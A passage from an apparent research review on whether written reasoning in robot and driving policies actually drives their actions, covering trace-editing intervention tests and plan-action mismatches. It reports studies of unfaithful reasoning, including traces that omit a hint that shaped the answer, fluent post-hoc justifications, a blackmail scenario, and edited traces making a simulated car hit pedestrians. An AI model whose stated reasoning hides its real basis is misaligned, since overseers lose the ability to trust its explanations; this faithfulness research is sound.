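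### ERVLA

The largest test of this idea so far is ERVLA, a policy from *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026). Its developers annotated 978,743 robot trajectories, nearly 2,600 hours in total, with goals, plans, object positions and descriptions of the next motion. During training, each example includes its reasoning trace with a probability of 50%. A marker controls whether the policy writes its reasoning, and in the benchmark tests it normally acts without writing.

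ERVLA combines a four-billion-parameter vision-language model with a separate component that generates movements from the model's internal state. During training, the vision-language model also has to propose five candidate movements and estimate how good each one is, which pushes it to represent information useful for acting. The movement component has no access to the positions where the model works out these candidates, so it can't copy them.

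The developers tested the policy on LIBERO-Plus without training on any of that benchmark's variations. They also used VLABench, a simulated benchmark with indirect instructions, unfamiliar objects and tasks that need common sense. Success rates are in percent:

| Policy | LIBERO-Plus | VLABench |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, the strongest earlier policy in the comparison | 85.5 | 48.1 |
| ERVLA | 86.9 | 53.2 |
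| Without training on traces | 70.8 | 40.9 |
| Without the candidate movements | 61.9 | 39.2 |
| Without the candidates, and with no feedback from the movement component to the language model | 76.5 | 42.6 |
| With the movement component able to see the candidates' positions | 84.7 | 47.2 |

Training on reasoning traces raised the policy's scores by 16 points on LIBERO-Plus and 12 on VLABench, although it wrote no reasoning during these tests. Removing the candidate movements from training lowered scores by even more, although the traces were still in the training data. Reasoning data alone evidently isn't enough, and the rest of the training has to connect it to movement. The developers don't report the finished policy's scores when it writes its reasoning, so it isn't known whether doing so would have improved the results further.

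On real robots, the advantage over π0.5 was small, at 55% against 53% in 100 trials each. It was larger for indirect instructions such as "put away the object that is not a fruit" (42% against 31%), but with only 25 trials per policy this could be chance.

The developers also tested which kinds of reasoning help, using a simpler policy that generates its text and actions in a single sequence. Without reasoning traces, it scored 19.0% on VLABench. Adding only the goal, the plan or the current sub-task lowered the score by about a point. Adding a movement phrase raised it by 4.1 points, the gripper's future path in the image by 4.8, and all fields together by 8.2. This supports the suspicion that much of Embodied Chain-of-Thought's gain came from text close to a rough draft of the action.

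Random omission also reduced the harm from noisy automatic labels in large robot datasets, where a box around the same bowl can jump between nearly identical frames. When the simpler policy was pre-trained on Bridge data with such boxes, its VLABench score was 6.1 points lower than when it was pre-trained on the same data without traces. With random omission, the score was only 1.0 point lower. A policy that often has to act without a trace has less opportunity to become dependent on bad traces.

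### When traces help a weak driving model and hurt a strong one

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies real driving agents much like the invented agents at the start of this section. The researchers, who are not the group that built OneTwoVLA, used data from cars made by their employer, Li Auto. In their navigation task, the policy has to find a place such as the exit or the lift in an underground car park, so it looks at signs and arrows and chooses a command such as "turn right". In their path task, it drives towards a target on an open road by predicting five waypoints.

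They started from three versions of one model, with the same architecture but different amounts of earlier training. For the weakest, they had joined an already trained image model to an already trained language model and trained only the link between them. The middle version had learned from general driving data, and the strongest also from expert annotations of traffic signs. Lin and colleagues then trained each version on the two tasks, with and without traces before the decision. They scored navigation by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong commands and missed ones, and paths by average displacement error:

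| Starting model | Navigation F1, no traces | Navigation F1, traces first | Path error, no traces | Path error, traces first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 63.7 | 68.9 | 2.23 m | 1.95 m |
| Middle | 70.4 | 69.1 | 1.75 m | 1.87 m |
| Strongest | 73.5 | 72.1 | 1.82 m | 1.83 m |

Traces clearly helped the weakest model. The stronger models did slightly worse with them, but with about 5,000 navigation scenes in the test, chance could account for part of the difference of just over a point. The clearest result in the table is that a five-point benefit disappeared as the model improved.

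ERVLA's developers found the opposite pattern when they trained nine vision-language models as robot policies. On average across the five parts of VLABench, reasoning traces lowered the score of the weakest model, PaliGemma-2, from 19.5% to 14.0% and raised the score of the strongest, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 18.0% to 30.0%.

The break-even calculation suggests a way to reconcile the two. From the weakest driving model to the strongest, the direct score rose by ten points and the score with traces by only three. Among the robot policies, the strongest model did no better than the weakest without traces but more than twice as well with them. Whether a stronger model benefits from traces would then depend on whether its direct score or its score with traces improves faster. This explanation holds only if the robot policies wrote their traces during the test, which *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought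 for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* doesn't make clear.

### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Lin and colleagues then reversed the order of the output. In their decide-then-explain format, the training examples contain the same text and the same decisions, but the decision comes first. With d for the decision, r for the trace, v for the image and p for the prompt, the policy becomes

p(d, r | v, p) = p(d | v, p) × p(r | d, v, p)

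The first factor doesn't contain r, so the text can't affect the decision it accompanies. The text can still affect training, because the same network has to learn to produce it.

To measure what the decision depends on, they defined two quantities. The visual conditional contribution compares the log-probability of the correct decision with the real image and with a black one:

c_v = log p(d | v, p) − log p(d | black image, p)

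The reasoning conditional contribution does the same for the trace, replacing it with meaningless filler of equal length:

c_r = log p(d | v, p, r) − log p(d | v, p, filler)

Both are averages over the test set. A value near zero means removing the input makes little difference, and a negative value means the input makes the correct decision less likely. The table gives the navigation results for the strongest model. The hybrid policy was trained on an equal mixture of both orders.

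| Training | Order in the test | F1 | c_v | c_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | No text | 73.5 | not measured | not applicable |
| Think-then-act | Think-then-act | 72.1 | 0.25 | 1.81 |
| Decide-then-explain | Decide-then-explain | 74.5 | 1.27 | not applicable |
| Hybrid | Think-then-act | 71.7 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Hybrid | Decide-then-explain | 74.0 | 1.85 | not applicable |

If the logarithms are natural, a c_r of 1.81 means that the correct command was about six times as probable with the policy's own trace as with filler. It was only 1.3 times as probable with the real image as with a black one. When the decision came first, the ratio for the image rose to about 3.6.

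Lin and colleagues conclude that putting the decision first makes the policy rely more on what it perceives. That is plausible, but the low c_v in think-then-act order doesn't show that the policy made little use of the camera. The policy may have read the exit sign from the image, written it down and then decided from the text. They also report c_r as 0.00 for decide-then-explain, but there is no text yet when the policy decides, so the value is zero by design. They acknowledge elsewhere that the proper entry is "not applicable".

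The decide-then-explain policy beat the policy without traces by one point, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the text's effect on training. The gap between it and the think-then-act policy was 2.4 points, but those two policies differ in both training and run-time order. The abstract mentions a test in which a policy trained to think first must decide first, but the paper gives no results for it.

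The hybrid comes closest to filling this gap, because its two rows use the same weights. It scored 2.3 points higher when it decided first than when it wrote first. When it wrote first, it scored almost the same as the ordinary think-then-act policy but depended far less on its text (a c_r of 0.31 against 1.81).

The order mattered less for the path task. The average error was 1.80 metres with the decision first, 1.83 with the trace first and 1.82 with no traces.

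Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on a robot arm by training OpenVLA on LIBERO-90 with traces that Chen and colleagues had used. Success was 62.0% without traces, 67.1% with traces first and 69.2% with traces last. The 62.0% comes from an earlier publication, so it isn't a matched baseline. The other two figures each rest on about 900 episodes, so the two-point difference between them could easily be chance. Lin and colleagues also excluded episodes in which the robot never moved, which removes some failures.

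They also used prompts, without retraining, to change the order in two models that answer questions about videos. Answering first was better in all six comparisons, by one to four points. This isolates the effect of order well, but answering a question about a video is a different task from controlling a vehicle.

Deciding first also lets a car act as soon as it has its three-token command and produce the explanation later or not at all. The drawback for readers of the explanation is that the policy writes it with the decision already in its input, so editing the text wouldn't change the turn, and the policy can produce a fluent justification for a wrong turn as readily as for a right one.

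### Replacing the trace with a wrong one

Lin and colleagues also ran an intervention test on the strongest think-then-act policy. In every navigation scene, they replaced its reasoning trace with one fixed passage, describing a right-turn exit sign and ending with the decision to turn right, and left the image and the rest of the input unchanged. In the path task, the fixed passage describes a silver car parked on the right and recommends steering towards it.

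In a second version, they kept the policy's own trace but changed its direction words, so a decision to turn left became a decision to turn right.

| Trace | Navigation F1 | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 72.1 | 1.83 m |
| The same wrong passage everywhere | 11.8 | 2.00 m |
| The policy's own, with directions changed | 16.8 | 1.88 m |

In navigation, the policy followed the planted text even when the image contradicted it, so b in the break-even calculation was close to zero. Such a policy can hardly be more accurate than the conclusions it writes, which would explain why traces stop helping once choosing actions directly is just as accurate.

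The path barely changed. The fixed passage increased the error by about 9%, and the changed directions increased it by 3%, although some of the path traces contained no direction words to change. The c_r for paths was also only 0.09. So the same model, trained in the same way, hardly depended on its text for paths, although it depended on it almost completely for the other kind of output.

A possible reason, Yin and colleagues argue, is that text and actions are such different kinds of output that supervised training can't guarantee the text influences a VLA's actions. The navigation command, however, is text. If the trace ends with "turn right", the policy only has to repeat the phrase to give the command, but it can't produce five pairs of coordinates that way.

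That also casts doubt on how Lin and colleagues interpret the drop to 16.8 in their second version. They take it as proof that the policy follows the conclusion of its reasoning and doesn't just match words, but changing the direction words changes both the conclusion and the words. In their printed example, the edited trace still mentions a "left-turn elevator sign" but ends with a decision to turn right. The low score suggests that the policy mostly copied the last direction it read, since a policy that followed the argument would have some reason to turn left.

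A better test would take a trace that doesn't state the decision and change the evidence in it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes another approach, an experiment that swaps object names in a robot arm's reasoning.

### Better-written traces

Lin and colleagues' original traces contained a lot of clutter. A multimodal model had described each scene freely, mentioning an average of 4.2 things unrelated to the task, such as the zone number on a pillar. Generic safety advice appeared in 85% of the traces.

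To produce an improved set of traces, a program first worked out the decision from the relevant signs and their positions. The multimodal model then only had to put this short chain of reasoning into words. The new traces were about 40% shorter, averaged 0.3 irrelevant details each and contained no safety advice.

| Strongest model | Navigation F1 | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| No traces | 73.5 | 1.82 m |
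| Original traces first | 72.1 | 1.83 m |
| Original traces last | 74.5 | 1.80 m |
| Improved traces first | 73.9 | 1.74 m |

With the improved traces, writing first was no longer harmful. In navigation it did slightly better than using no traces, and it gave the strongest model its lowest path error in any of the experiments. Lin and colleagues still recommend deciding first, because good traces take a lot of resources to produce and a policy that depends on its text remains vulnerable to mistakes in it. Both reasons are fair, but the results don't support a general rule that a strong model should act before it writes. Lin and colleagues also don't report results for the improved traces in decide-then-explain order, so it isn't clear how much of that format's advantage would remain if the text were better.

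Other researchers can't yet check the central finding, that traces help weak models and hurt strong ones. The driving data are private, and Lin and colleagues note that public benchmarks generally lack a matching series of models at different stages of training. Their LIBERO-90 experiment uses public data but only one starting model, so it can't show whether the benefit shrinks as models improve.

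## Editing the reasoning to test whether the action depends on it

When Lin and colleagues replaced their driving model's whole reasoning trace with a fixed passage about a right-turn sign, its navigation commands followed the passage, but its paths hardly changed. In other intervention tests, researchers cut the trace short, delete it, fill it with nonsense or change a single claim, and each edit tests something different.

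If the researchers fix the policy's random choices as well as its other inputs, any change in the action comes from the edit. What a change means depends on the kind of edit:

| Edit | If the action changes | If the action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and force an action | The missing text mattered, or a half-finished trace confuses the policy | The policy had already settled on its action |
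| Delete the trace | The policy needs some text before it acts | The observation is enough for this action, though a different text might still change it |
| Replace it with nonsense of equal length | The meaning mattered, or the nonsense itself disturbs the policy | This action didn't require meaningful text |
| Change one claim | The action depends on the claim, or on the words that express it | The policy doesn't use the claim, or the observation overrides it |
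| Transplant a trace from another situation | The text can pull the action away from what the observation calls for | The observation is the stronger influence here |

### The early tests on language models

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed early versions of several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a language model with 175 billion parameters that wrote about four sentences of reasoning before it answered a multiple-choice question. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In other runs, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there, replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, or had another model reword it.

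The results varied widely across the eight sets of questions. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so the model's answer was usually determined before it wrote any reasoning.

Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no better accuracy than leaving it out, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come just from processing more tokens. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the exact wording probably didn't carry useful information beyond its plain meaning.

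On one set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting the reasoning short changed the answers more than on any other set except algebra. A model's answers can therefore depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning barely improves accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. They suspect that a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can already answer without it. Lin and colleagues' strongest driving model doesn't fit this pattern, because in navigation it followed its reasoning almost completely even though it did just as well without any.

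Each of these tests can rule out one way for reasoning to be unfaithful, but none proves that it is faithful. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to observe the model's real process, so they could not check their results against it.

### How unnatural text can mislead

An edited trace is usually one the policy would never have written. The test underestimates how much the text matters if the policy ignores a sentence because it is out of place, and overestimates it if the strange wording disturbs the action for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

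*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured the first problem in language models. In fictional scenarios where a model might blackmail someone, the researchers inserted sentences into its reasoning that might discourage it, such as an expression of doubt. Some sentences were handwritten or taken from other traces. The model wrote others itself when the researchers had it rewrite the trace from that point several times. The handwritten and borrowed sentences had effects close to zero. The model's own sentences, though similar in meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely.

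These models could keep reasoning after the inserted sentence and could therefore reject it. An edit may have more effect on a robot policy that goes straight from the edited trace to the movement, because no further reasoning can correct it. Unfamiliar wording remains a problem for both kinds of model.

One control is to reinsert the policy's own unedited trace through the same procedure, which should leave the action unchanged. Another is to insert a paraphrase, which measures the effect of changing only the wording. If reversing a decision in the trace moves a car's path by 50 centimetres and rewording it moves the path by 40, the change in meaning accounts for only about 10 centimetres.

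Macar and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint about a professor's opinion, and collected traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then transplanted the opening sentences of these traces into prompts that had no hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had shaped the reasoning without appearing in it, so an answer can depend heavily on a trace that leaves out the real reason for it.

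### Forcing a robot to act early

The action-faithfulness score applies the cutting test to a robot arm. Duan and colleagues introduced it to check whether reusing old reasoning weakens the link between text and movement. Their procedure closely matches Lanham and colleagues' procedure, but Duan and colleagues credit the idea to a different paper on faithfulness.

A multiple-choice answer either changes or doesn't, but a movement can change by any amount. If a complete trace has N fields and leads to action A, and the policy has to act after only the first i fields and produces A_i, the score is

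AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions across all their dimensions. A high score means the remaining fields would have changed the movement considerably.

Over 1,000 steps on LIBERO, Fast ECoT scored about the same as the original Embodied Chain-of-Thought policy for most fields. It scored slightly lower when the policy had to act before listing the visible objects, perhaps because Fast ECoT's object list is always one step old. The asynchronous version generally scored lower.

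When the policy had to act with no reasoning, the score was notably low, meaning the movement was close to the one it made after the full trace. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because they built on OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning. That is plausible, but it makes the higher scores later in the trace harder to interpret. If an empty trace hardly changes the movement and a half-finished one changes it more, some of the change may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing reasoning. Filling the same fields with neutral text would help separate the two effects.

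The score also doesn't distinguish better movements from worse ones. Two action sequences can differ slightly at every step and both put the bowl on the plate, while a single difference at the moment of grasping can make one succeed and the other fail.

### Swapping the names of objects

Trinh, Azam and colleagues ran a more complete causal test in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, measuring success over whole episodes. They tested DeepThinkVLA, which Yin and colleagues designed so that a written plan would make the right movement easier to predict.

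A simple program makes the edit, using a list of 29 object names from the LIBERO benchmark. It finds every listed name in a text and replaces it with another from the list, always using the same replacement for the same object. For example, "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The rest of the text stays the same, so the result is fluent and wrong only about the object. The program works equally well on instructions and reasoning traces.

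The main experiment used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal. Since these share one scene, the policy can't tell from the camera image whether to open a drawer or turn on the stove, and has to learn that from text. Each of the four conditions had 600 episodes:

| Condition | Instruction | Trace | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | The policy's own | 97.3 |
| Trace altered | Correct | The policy's own, with names swapped | 76.5 |
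| Instruction altered | Names swapped | Written from the altered instruction | 11.5 |
| Correct trace restored | Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

For the last condition, the program ran the policy twice at each decision. In the first run, the policy received the correct instruction and the current image, and the program saved its trace but discarded its movements. In the second, the policy received the altered instruction, the same image and the saved trace. The robot carried out the movements from the second run, so the correct instruction could affect them only through the trace.

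The last two conditions had identical instructions and starting positions, but they differed by 47.8 points (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8). Restoring the trace improved results on all ten tasks (exact p = 0.001). If the trace had only repeated information the policy already got from the image and the instruction, restoring it would have made no difference.

The improvement varied greatly between tasks. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3% to 90%, but success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from 0% to 10%, compared with 92% in the clean condition.

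Trinh and colleagues also looked at recordings of five episodes in which the robot was instructed to turn on the stove but the trace named something else. In three, the trace named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the trace named cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went for the cream cheese and failed, even though one of these traces described turning the knob on the cream cheese. Five episodes prove little, but they suggest that a false name does most harm when it matches an object in the scene.

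### The prediction that failed

Trinh and colleagues hypothesized that the trace, not the instruction, determines which object the robot acts on. If so, restoring the correct trace should recover nearly all the success lost to a wrong instruction. Before running that condition, they recorded a prediction that success would be only 5 to 15 points lower than in the clean condition. Success was actually 38.0 points lower than in the clean condition.

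They had also expected a wrong instruction with a correct trace to do less harm than a correct instruction with a wrong trace. Instead, it did more, with a loss of 38.0 points compared with 20.8. They didn't test this difference for significance because they had calculated beforehand that ten tasks were too few. The comparison is also uneven because the program altered the instruction once per task but the trace at every decision.

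The experiment therefore supports the claim that the trace influences the movement, but contradicts the stronger claim that almost no other text does. The instruction stays in the policy's input while the policy computes the movement, so it can influence the movement directly, as the camera image can. Without the recorded prediction, a 48-point improvement could easily have been mistaken for evidence of the stronger claim.

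Some of the 38-point shortfall may have other causes. Two texts that contradict each other might disrupt the policy's behavior even if it would normally follow the trace. The insertion procedure may also have contributed, because the program accidentally added a second pair of start and end markers around each inserted trace. The policy normally produces only one pair around its reasoning, so the input was in a format it doesn't normally produce. This error affected both conditions with inserted traces and neither of the others.

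Trinh and colleagues checked the effect at only one moment in one task. Putting the policy's own trace back in changed its first movement by at most 0.024, about a quarter of the largest component of that movement through space (0.092). That change isn't negligible, and they didn't measure how it affects success over a whole episode. The extra markers contain no information about the stove or the wine bottle, so they can't explain why the robot returned to the right task, but they may have made the improvement look larger or smaller than it was.

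Restoring the correct trace also changes two things at once. It supplies the right name and removes the wrong one, and either could have helped. Testing the altered instruction with an empty trace would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the wrong name alone.

### Why the trace mattered less on other tasks

In an earlier round of tests, swapping names in the trace lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, but only by 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. Trinh and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each suite relies on language to determine what to do.

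Every task in LIBERO-Spatial is to put one of two identical bowls on a plate, so the text only has to specify which bowl. Swapping names leaves descriptions of position unchanged, which may be another reason the loss was small. In LIBERO-Object, the robot always puts something in a basket, and each of the ten tasks has its own scene. LIBERO-Long has ten tasks in nine scenes, so in most of them, such as the kitchen with the two moka pots, a policy can select the right task from the scene alone.

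The explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it afterward. They had planned to test it across all 40 tasks by counting similar objects in each scene, but dropped the analysis before calculating anything because the count was nearly the same for every task within a suite. The figures also come from an older version of the software, although the loss on LIBERO-Goal was similar in the new one.

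If the explanation is right, a small effect on LIBERO-Object is weak evidence that the same policy would ignore its trace in a home, where a robot can be asked to do hundreds of tasks in one kitchen. An intervention test measures dependence in a particular situation, and it can detect much dependence only where the text holds information that the policy can't get elsewhere.

Trinh and colleagues compared six corruptions of the trace across the 40 tasks, including shuffled sentences, reversed directions and random tokens, and the name swap did the most damage. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) summarize the work as showing that DeepThinkVLA's movements respond to object names but not to the order of the steps, spatial words or whether the text is coherent. This suggests that DeepThinkVLA uses its trace more to identify the target than as a chain of reasoning.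 However, Karnik, Lee and colleagues' own substitutions on LIBERO-Plus had limited effects on the same policy.

Other policies may depend more heavily on their text. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment with a policy called GraspVLA in which the instruction and the trace described different tasks. The robot completed the task described in the trace in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

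### Driving models that react to the wrong thing

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator. One of them, ORION, answers three questions before it plans a path: what the scene looks like, which objects matter, and what the car should do. The researchers replaced these answers on an empty city street and measured how much further or less far the car planned to travel in the next three seconds:

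| Text given to ORION | Change in planned distance (m) |
|---|---|
| Its own text, put back in | 0.00 |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 |
| The traffic light is red, so stop | +0.22 |
| The road is clear, so accelerate | +0.17 |
| A text from a moment when ORION had braked | −0.43 |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 |
| The word "depicts" 3 times in each answer | +0.23 |
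| The word "depicts" 150 times in each answer | −3.72 |

ORION sped up when the text contained an instruction to stop for a pedestrian. It braked when the text contained a recommendation to keep the current speed because the road was clear, and that text worked just as well with its words in random order. Repeating the word "depicts" many times had the strongest effect. Nguyen and colleagues chose that word because it appears in all of ORION's traces on this street.

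Watching ORION drive without editing its text would have given a very different impression, because in most situations its text matched its actions more often than the other two models' text did. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text and driving both respond to the same camera images, but that the meaning of the text doesn't control the driving. Editing the text still changes the driving, but through features such as length and individual words.

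Alpamayo 1.5's planned motion changed in line with the meaning of the inserted text. An instruction to stop for a stationary car reduced the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.39 metres, and text about a pedestrian reduced it by 0.35 metres. An instruction to accelerate increased the distance by 0.08 metres. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing. When the text about the stationary car was repeated at every step, the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than normal after about six seconds.

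The researchers then put real obstacles in the simulated road and edited Alpamayo's reasoning to describe the road as clear. Without the edit, Alpamayo always stopped. With it, Alpamayo hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the edit had no effect. The policy apparently relies on its text when the image is less clear, and on the image when an obstacle is obvious.

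The effects measured for Alpamayo are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Alpamayo was trained on real camera footage, so CARLA's unfamiliar graphics may weaken its vision and make it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures for Alpamayo as upper bounds. ORION was trained in CARLA, so this concern doesn't apply to it.

### The same question with recorded traffic

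In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested both Alpamayo models on recordings in the models' usual format, which avoids the problem of unfamiliar graphics. They also tested ORION and AutoVLA, another driving policy that writes its reasoning before acting.

For each scene they measured the average distance between the path planned with the edited text and the path planned with the model's own text. They then subtracted the change that a paraphrase caused:

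Δ(edit) = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

A value of zero means that the edit moved the path no more than rewording did. As a yardstick, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives average changes in centimetres:

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten to be wrong | Decision negated with a template | Cameras blanked |
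|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 67 | 44 | 11 | 26 | 4 | 258 |
| ORION | 18 | 19 | 2 | −2 | 11 | 241 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 22 | 3 | 7 | 48 | 10 | 324 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 48 | 64 | 60 | 328 |

The results for ORION and Alpamayo 1.5 agree with the simulator tests. Removing ORION's reasoning text affected its actions more than changing the decision in that text, which had no more effect than a paraphrase. All three changes of meaning affected Alpamayo 1.5's actions.

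Deleting the text would, on its own, have been misleading about both AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. AutoVLA's path moved by 67 centimetres without any text, which suggests that it depends heavily on the reasoning, but most changes to what the text said had much smaller effects. Alpamayo 1.5's path hardly changed without the text, which suggests that the text doesn't matter, but a false decision in the text moved the path by about 60 centimetres. Perhaps the camera images usually lead Alpamayo 1.5 to the same manoeuvre as its own text, so deleting the text changes little, while a false text leads it to a different manoeuvre.

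In Alpamayo R1, the size of the effect depended on how the reasoning was edited. The model's trajectory moved by 48 centimetres when a language model rewrote the decision to be wrong, but by only 10 centimetres when a template negated the decision and 7 centimetres when the text came from another scene. A study using only one of these edits could have reported a strong effect of meaning or almost none, depending on which edit it chose.

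Nguyen and colleagues also found weaker effects in R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. They attribute the difference to the later model's reinforcement learning, which is a reasonable guess because that training aimed to make actions agree with the text. But they also report that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger underlying model and more training data, while Manalu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two. The cause remains uncertain until someone compares versions that differ only in reinforcement learning.

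Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak because even the most effective edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's planned path only 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. That is a demanding comparison, since a car without cameras can be expected to plan a very different path. The same edit moved the last point of the planned path by an average of 2.1 metres, which could be enough to make the car stop on a crossing instead of before it.

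## Whether the action matches the stated plan

Intervention tests show whether an agent's actions depend on its text. A simpler test is to watch whether the agent does what it has just written. An agent can pass one test and fail the other. ORION's text usually matched its driving, even though the meaning of the text didn't control the driving. Other agents write a correct plan and then do something else.

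### Correct reasoning, wrong button

Mismatches are easiest to see with discrete actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 language models play a game with a row of coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own hidden average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. It writes its reasoning before each press.

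The researchers told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to follow a standard rule called upper confidence bound. In the version the model wrote out, each button gets the score

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It is infinite for an untried button, so the rule tries every button before repeating any.

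The model's reasoning identified the highest-scoring button 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives this second figure as 64%. Perhaps the 58% is a share of all presses, since 58 is about two thirds of 87.)

In Schmied and colleagues' example, the model has pressed blue four times and green seven times. It correctly writes that all other buttons have an infinite score, and adds "We'll explore these later". It then writes that green has the highest score, and presses green. The press matches the model's stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicts the scores it wrote earlier. An untried button keeps its infinite score, so a model that has stopped exploring makes the same mistake at every remaining press.

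When the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, it nearly matched the rule's results, so the weakness seems specific to trying something new.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the models with two and nine billion parameters. After training, both models earned rewards closer to what they would have got by always pressing the best button. The smaller model had tried about 40% of the buttons in a ten-button game, and training raised this by 12 percentage points. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but their evidence is indirect because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, while the results after training come from the two smaller ones.

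### The Alpamayo driving models

A written plan is harder to compare with a car's path than with a button press. Much of the research on this question uses Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving VLAs. The model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) receives recent images from several cameras and a record of the car's motion. A vision-language model writes a short reasoning trace, and a separate component then produces 64 waypoints spaced a tenth of a second apart. It works with acceleration and curvature, which keeps the path drivable.

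NVIDIA required each reasoning trace used to train its driving model to name a driving decision and the visible evidence for it. It wanted to avoid the vague advice to be cautious and the references to later events in the video found in earlier datasets. After supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the reasoning and the action. This raised agreement by 37% on NVIDIA's own measure. Compared with a version that only outputs a path, the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases and left the road 35% less often in simulation.

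Manalu and colleagues tested whether the stated direction matched the planned path in the models' unedited outputs. They kept the scenes where the text said the car would move left or right, and noted which side the path ended on. For both Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, the stated direction gave almost no information about the side, but AutoVLA's results were sharply different.

Bends in the road may explain part of this. A car that moves into the left lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was pointing. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes the general problem that driving models often reason relative to the scene but output the path as raw coordinates. Bends could explain the whole result only if they affected the Alpamayo models much more than AutoVLA, which is possible if the models' stated plans tend to involve different manoeuvres.

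Alpamayo 2 Super, the newest model in the family, has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA suggests using its traces to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. That works only if the path follows the trace, which the published scores don't measure. They cover path accuracy (an error of 0.911 metres, against 0.916 for Alpamayo 1.5), reasoning (0.433 against 0.414) and simulated driving.

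### Better paths without better reasoning

In Foutter and colleagues' comparison of Alpamayo with and without reinforcement learning (described in the first section), sideways accuracy could improve even if the text did not. The 200 samples came from a public set of unusual driving situations, and the researchers scored forward position separately.

When the two versions' texts were of similar quality, reinforcement learning improved results for forward position by a similar amount whether or not the text fitted the scene. The version without reinforcement learning did better only where the texts differed and neither fitted the scene. The annotator's judgements divide the 200 samples into six groups, so at least one group has 33 samples or fewer, and its result is uncertain.

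### Five links to check

Foutter and colleagues trained their own driving planner to measure agreement at each step from image to path. The planner writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a manoeuvre with one label for speed and one for direction. It ends with 24 waypoints covering six seconds. An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks in the table.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did the judging. To see how far to trust it, four people judged the same 100 outputs. Cohen's κ measures agreement between two judges, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

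| Check | What has to fit | Gemini agrees with the human majority (%) | κ, two humans | κ, Gemini and a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scene description and image | 87 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Justification and scene | 87 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 3 | Manoeuvre and justification | 95 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Path and manoeuvre | 88 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 5 | Path and justification | 88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The percentages leave out outputs on which the four people split evenly. Gemini's verdicts agreed with people's about as well as people's verdicts agreed with each other, except on the second check. The verdict on a single output is still unreliable, because if the disagreements on the five checks were independent, Gemini's verdicts would match the majority on all five only about 56% of the time. Averages over thousands of outputs are more reliable, provided Gemini's errors are similar for every policy.

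The second check also differs from how Foutter and colleagues present it. They say it compares the scene description with the justification, but they instruct Gemini to ignore the description and compare the justification with the camera image. The check therefore doesn't test whether the two pieces of text agree. A trace could describe an ordinary road, justify a lane change by a fallen tree, and still pass because both statements fit the image.

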